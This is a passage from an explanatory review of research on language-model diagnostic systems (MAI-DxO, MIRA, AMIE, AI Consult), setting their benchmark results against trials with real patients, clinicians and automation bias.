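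SDBench also adds up the price of every test, which shows whether a system does well only by ordering everything. In the 2025 version, the doctors spent an average of $2,963 per case. One budget-limited setting of MAI-DxO got 79.9% of cases right at about $2,400 per case, while o3 alone got 78.6% right at $7,850. MAI-DxO's accuracy therefore did not depend on spending more than the doctors. But price is only a rough guide to whether a test is sensible. The researchers did not count medical risks, such as bleeding after a kidney biopsy, or the patient's discomfort and waiting time.

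Microsoft's panel of imaginary doctors also matters less than its prominence suggests. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, a Ukrainian report that draws on TechCrunch interviews, gives results for several models with and without it:

| Model | Hard cases, alone | Hard cases, with MAI-DxO | Emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
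| GPT-5 | 78.9% | About 83% | Little difference |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | Almost 87% | About 85% either way |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | Almost 69% | Not given |

On the emergency cases, GPT-5.5 with a short, simple prompt did as well as the full system, so a hospital that saw mostly ordinary patients might gain nothing from using the full system. GPT-5.5 is newer than GPT-5 but did worse on the hard cases when used alone, so a newer model is not necessarily better at gathering the information needed for a diagnosis.

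These results also support Rao and colleagues' theory that models settle on one answer too early, though less for the strongest models than for weaker ones. Nori and colleagues found that weaker models considered fewer possible diagnoses, and so never ordered the tests that would have confirmed or excluded the others. Among the models they tested, those that spent more on tests tended to be more accurate. The strongest models got most of the hard cases right from an initial description of two or three sentences, although MAI-DxO's devil's advocate may have helped some of them revise their early diagnoses.

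### MIRA and AMIE

In June 2026, *Nature* published studies of two more systems that have to manage a patient as well as diagnose a disease. The Next Web's *Two AIs just matched or beat doctors on diagnosis* summarises both.

Academic researchers in Germany built MIRA, which works inside a simulated medical record. It can choose from more than 85,000 actions, including tests, prescriptions and hospital admission. On more than 500 emergency cases, its diagnoses were right about 87% of the time, compared with 78% for a panel of six doctors. This is much better than the poor results Hager and colleagues reported for Llama 2 in 2024.

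MIRA ordered roughly twice as many tests as the doctors, however, which may explain some of its nine-point lead in accuracy. It was strongest on conditions with clear test results, such as pancreatitis and appendicitis. AKI also has a clear test, but there is often no clear test for its cause. A system with MIRA's strengths might therefore be better at spotting that the 72-year-old woman has AKI than at deciding whether dehydration or damaged tubules caused it.

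AMIE comes from Google and runs on its Gemini model. The *Nature* study compared it with 21 British general practitioners on 100 cases, each covering several visits. AMIE matched the doctors on clinical reasoning, and its treatment plans followed official guidelines more closely. It also did better on a set of difficult decisions about medicines.

A scoring system that rewards guideline adherence favours the model, because doctors sometimes have good reasons to depart from guidelines. For example, a guideline might recommend fluids for a dehydrated patient with AKI, while her doctor gives less fluid because her heart is weak. A marker who compared the plan with the guideline alone could count that as an error. The Marburg test had a similar bias, since it was based on the KDIGO guideline.

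Both studies used simulated patients and clean text. Neither system had to examine anyone, interpret a scan or notice that a patient looked worse than the notes suggested. The Next Web reports that the versions tested were around two years out of date, so current systems may do better. *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities* (Palepu, August 2026) announced a later Google study of AMIE in live video consultations, though the setting was still simulated.

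A simulated patient also answers more helpfully than many real ones. When MAI-DxO asks the Gatekeeper about medicines, it gets an accurate reply in clinical language, but the woman with AKI might not think to mention the ibuprofen. SDBench therefore tests whether a system chooses good questions, but not whether it can get a complete answer from someone who is ill, worried or mistaken about what matters.

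### What happened when members of the public used chatbots

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to use one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. Participants imagined having the symptoms described in scenarios written by doctors. They had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance.

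The researchers also gave the scenarios straight to the models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+:

| Task | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Choosing the right level of care | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People using a chatbot did no better on either task than the control group, although the models alone scored 94.9% in this study. GPT-4o got full marks in the Marburg study. Neither score predicted how much an ordinary user would benefit.

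Participants did not always give the model all the relevant details. One participant with a gallstones scenario told the chatbot, Command R+, only about severe stomach pains that could cause vomiting and seemed to follow takeaway food. The participant did not mention where the pain was, an important clue, and it suggested indigestion.

GPT-4o mentioned at least one relevant condition in about two-thirds of its conversations, but participants named one in only about a third of their final answers. The models usually offered several possibilities, and users often could not tell which deserved attention. Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Two people sent similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain, and a chatbot advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

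The team then replaced the participants with language models that played the patient. These simulated users named a relevant condition about 60% of the time, far more often than the real people did. MAI-DxO, MIRA and AMIE may therefore do worse with real patients, since their best-known results come from simulated ones. Their scores would not necessarily fall by as much, because MAI-DxO and AMIE lead the conversation and ask their own questions, whereas the Oxford models mostly responded to whatever people chose to type.

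Participants in the trial were imagining their symptoms, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or take the advice more seriously. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask more follow-up questions and be better at putting the urgent possibility first.

In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji cites the Oxford trial and argues that the decisive test for such tools will be real-world triage, where he thinks human clinicians still do better. He is persuasive about the test, but the Oxford trial cannot confirm that clinicians do better, because it had no group that spoke to a doctor or nurse. A clinician on the phone, too, would have had to deal with vague descriptions and callers who misremembered the advice.

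### AMIE with patients who had appointments

Google has also tried AMIE on real patients. AMIE interviewed them by text before urgent primary care appointments at a Boston hospital, while a physician watched every conversation live and could stop it. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that 114 patients enrolled and 98 completed both the chat and the appointment.

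The physicians never had to stop any of the 98 conversations under the safety rules they had set in advance. They noted one made-up statement and corrected or added to as many as six conversations. This is encouraging, but 98 patients are too few to rule out uncommon dangers, since the true rate of stops could still be as high as 3.7%, or about one patient in 27.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) concludes that AMIE and the primary care physicians produced differential diagnoses and treatment plans of similar overall quality. AMIE had only the text of its own conversation, not the patients' medical records. Its diagnoses were also accurate when the researchers compared them with final diagnoses established by later tests, a stronger standard than the admission diagnoses used in the Chinese study of real records.

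The study is therefore some of the best evidence that a model can do the early part of a diagnosis with a real person. It does not show that AMIE matches a doctor who works without it, because some of the physicians had read AMIE's transcript before they saw the patient, and its questions may have improved their own lists of possible diagnoses. These physicians found the transcript helpful for preparing in 33 of 44 visits.

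The study also had no comparison group of patients who skipped the chat, so it cannot show whether the conversations led to better or faster care. Google announced it under the title *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), but the study was not designed to confirm that possibility. Google's parent company paid for the research.

A chat like this could help a patient with AKI even if the model never suggested a diagnosis. The doctor would start the visit knowing about the three days of vomiting and, if the chat had covered medication, the ibuprofen. That might prompt an earlier creatinine test, but the chat alone could not detect the AKI.

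Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which also worked with Google on the AMIE study. Сизов reports that patients will receive their normal care, and those who agree will also consult MAI-DxO. The researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors'. This will test MAI-DxO on patients who give vague answers and on those with nothing seriously wrong. But if the doctors treat everyone as usual, the study will provide little evidence about whether the system's advice changes what happens to patients.

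### Errors and outcomes in Kenyan clinics

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the results of a study in Nairobi that gave clinicians a model's advice while they were treating patients. The study took place at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics that worked with OpenAI on the tool, AI Consult.

AI Consult reads the clinician's notes during the visit without being prompted, checks them for possible mistakes and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Green means it has found no problem, and red means it has found a possibly serious one that the clinician should review. The clinician still makes the decision. This avoids one weakness in the Oxford trial, because the clinician doesn't have to know when to ask for help or how to describe the problem.

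The researchers compared 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had AI Consult and others did not. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the visits for mistakes. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

Those percentages are relative, so if clinicians had made a diagnostic error in 20 of every 100 visits, a 16% reduction would lower that to about 17. Some of the improvement may also be in the notes rather than the care. AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill gaps in their records, and the reviewers judged each visit by its record. A clinician who had always asked about ibuprofen, but started writing it down only because of the tool, could appear to have improved.

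The study did not establish that the tool improved patient outcomes. Of the patients whose clinicians had the tool, 3.8% later reported that they did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant.

The tool may still have made a difference to patients. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so a real benefit would be hard to detect. To reliably detect a fall from 4.3% to 3.8%, a trial would need about 24,000 patients in each group, or more if patients of the same clinician tended to have similar results. Fewer errors are still good news, particularly in treatment. But one missed case of mild AKI might heal by itself while another might lead to dialysis, and both would count equally in a simple tally of errors.

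Korom and colleagues attribute the results partly to Penda's active efforts to get clinicians to use the tool. A hospital that simply switched on a similar system might see a smaller effect, as the unused suggestions in the REFINe trial indicate.

There is much less evidence of this sort in kidney medicine. The doctors in REFINe did not treat the patients in their cases. Churpek and colleagues followed real patients, but their trial did not involve a language model. The designers of a kidney version of AI Consult could still learn from the older electronic alerts, which had little effect unless hospitals tied them to specific actions. A red signal showing only that creatinine had risen might fail in the same way. It would have a better chance of working if it also prompted the ward team to stop the ibuprofen and check for a blockage.

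### Whether doctors catch a model's mistakes

Russ and colleagues want doctors to keep final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment. The German Society of Internal Medicine, at whose congress they had a stand, took the same position on 1 December 2026. According to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *DGIM mahnt zu besonnenem Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2026), Claus Vogelmeier, who chairs the society's commission on digital medicine, said that letting AI make medical decisions without a doctor's control is still too risky.

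Vogelmeier considers AI already useful for writing doctors' letters, summarising findings and searching guidelines. For differential diagnosis and treatment planning, he would accept a model's output only as an additional opinion, which a doctor must always check. He thinks it is too early to use AI in complex emergencies.

Vogelmeier's position is closer to that of Russ and colleagues than it first appears. The Marburg team expects models to be particularly useful in emergency departments, but was thinking of fast access to guideline knowledge, and Vogelmeier accepts guideline searches. In practice, it is hard to keep these searches separate from diagnosis, because a doctor who has just asked a chatbot for the creatinine threshold for stage 2 AKI can ask in the next message why this patient has it.

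The argument for keeping a doctor in charge is strong, because a doctor can examine the patient, ask a relative what other medicines the patient may be taking, and answer for the result. The clinical reference service epocrates reported in *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) that o1 had outperformed physicians in the study by Brodeur and colleagues, but still advises treating such models as a second opinion until researchers have tested them prospectively.

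But requiring a doctor to check the answer helps only if doctors notice the wrong answers and accept the right ones. REFINe had too few wrong suggestions to test whether doctors notice them, and its doctors rejected or ignored more than half of the suggestions that would have corrected a mistake.

A randomised experiment with 101 radiologists provides better evidence. LMU University Hospital's *Medical diagnoses* (2026) describes how researchers from Munich and elsewhere asked the radiologists to diagnose real patients from CT and MRI scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw a language model's output in one of three forms: a diagnosis alone, a differential diagnosis, or a step-by-step explanation covering the image features, the clinical clues and the reasons for excluding other diseases.

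Of the three forms, step-by-step explanations helped most, with accuracy 12.2 percentage points higher than in the group without AI. When the model was wrong, radiologists given a differential diagnosis were more likely to follow the model. The researchers interpret this as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were more likely to recognise errors.

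This experiment supports Bentegeac and colleagues' suggestion that presentation matters. It also eases the worry that a good explanation mainly makes mistakes more persuasive. However, the result may depend on the setting, because the radiologists could compare each step with the scan in front of them. A doctor who read that the woman's AKI was due to dehydration could check her blood pressure and urine, but could not check an explanation based on a medicine list that left out the ibuprofen.

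The finding about lists is more worrying, because a list of possible causes is what a doctor most needs at the start of a case. Producing that list was also what models did worst in the Boston study. According to the Munich team, a model's list can seem complete, which makes doctors less likely to think beyond it. Doctors who wrote their own list before looking at the model's, roughly as the participants in REFINe did, would have some protection, since any cause on only one list would stand out.

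Vogelmeier's rule also depends on the doctor knowing enough to check the model. The low scores at the Marburg stand suggest that many internists, the group he represents, could not rely on memory to spot a wrong threshold or a missing cause. They could look up the threshold in a minute, but they would first need a reason to doubt the model. Vogelmeier himself speaks of "extreme deficits" in doctors' training in AI.

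Close supervision can make up for some of this. In the AMIE study, a physician watched every conversation live, which is why somebody noticed the made-up statement. But a clinic that did the same for every patient would use up much of the time the chatbot was supposed to save. Checking only the finished transcript would save time, but a reader would be less likely to notice that AMIE had left out a question.

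Mandatory checking can also make results worse when the model is right more often than the doctor. In REFINe, GPT-5 alone did better than the doctors who saw its suggestions and had the final say. This result doesn't justify removing the doctor, because the cases were tidy written descriptions and a wrong answer harmed nobody. But a hospital should count the good advice its doctors reject as well as the bad advice they follow. Vogelmeier doesn't think accuracy in tests is enough, and he wants proof that such tools improve treatment, prevent errors and leave more time to talk to patients.
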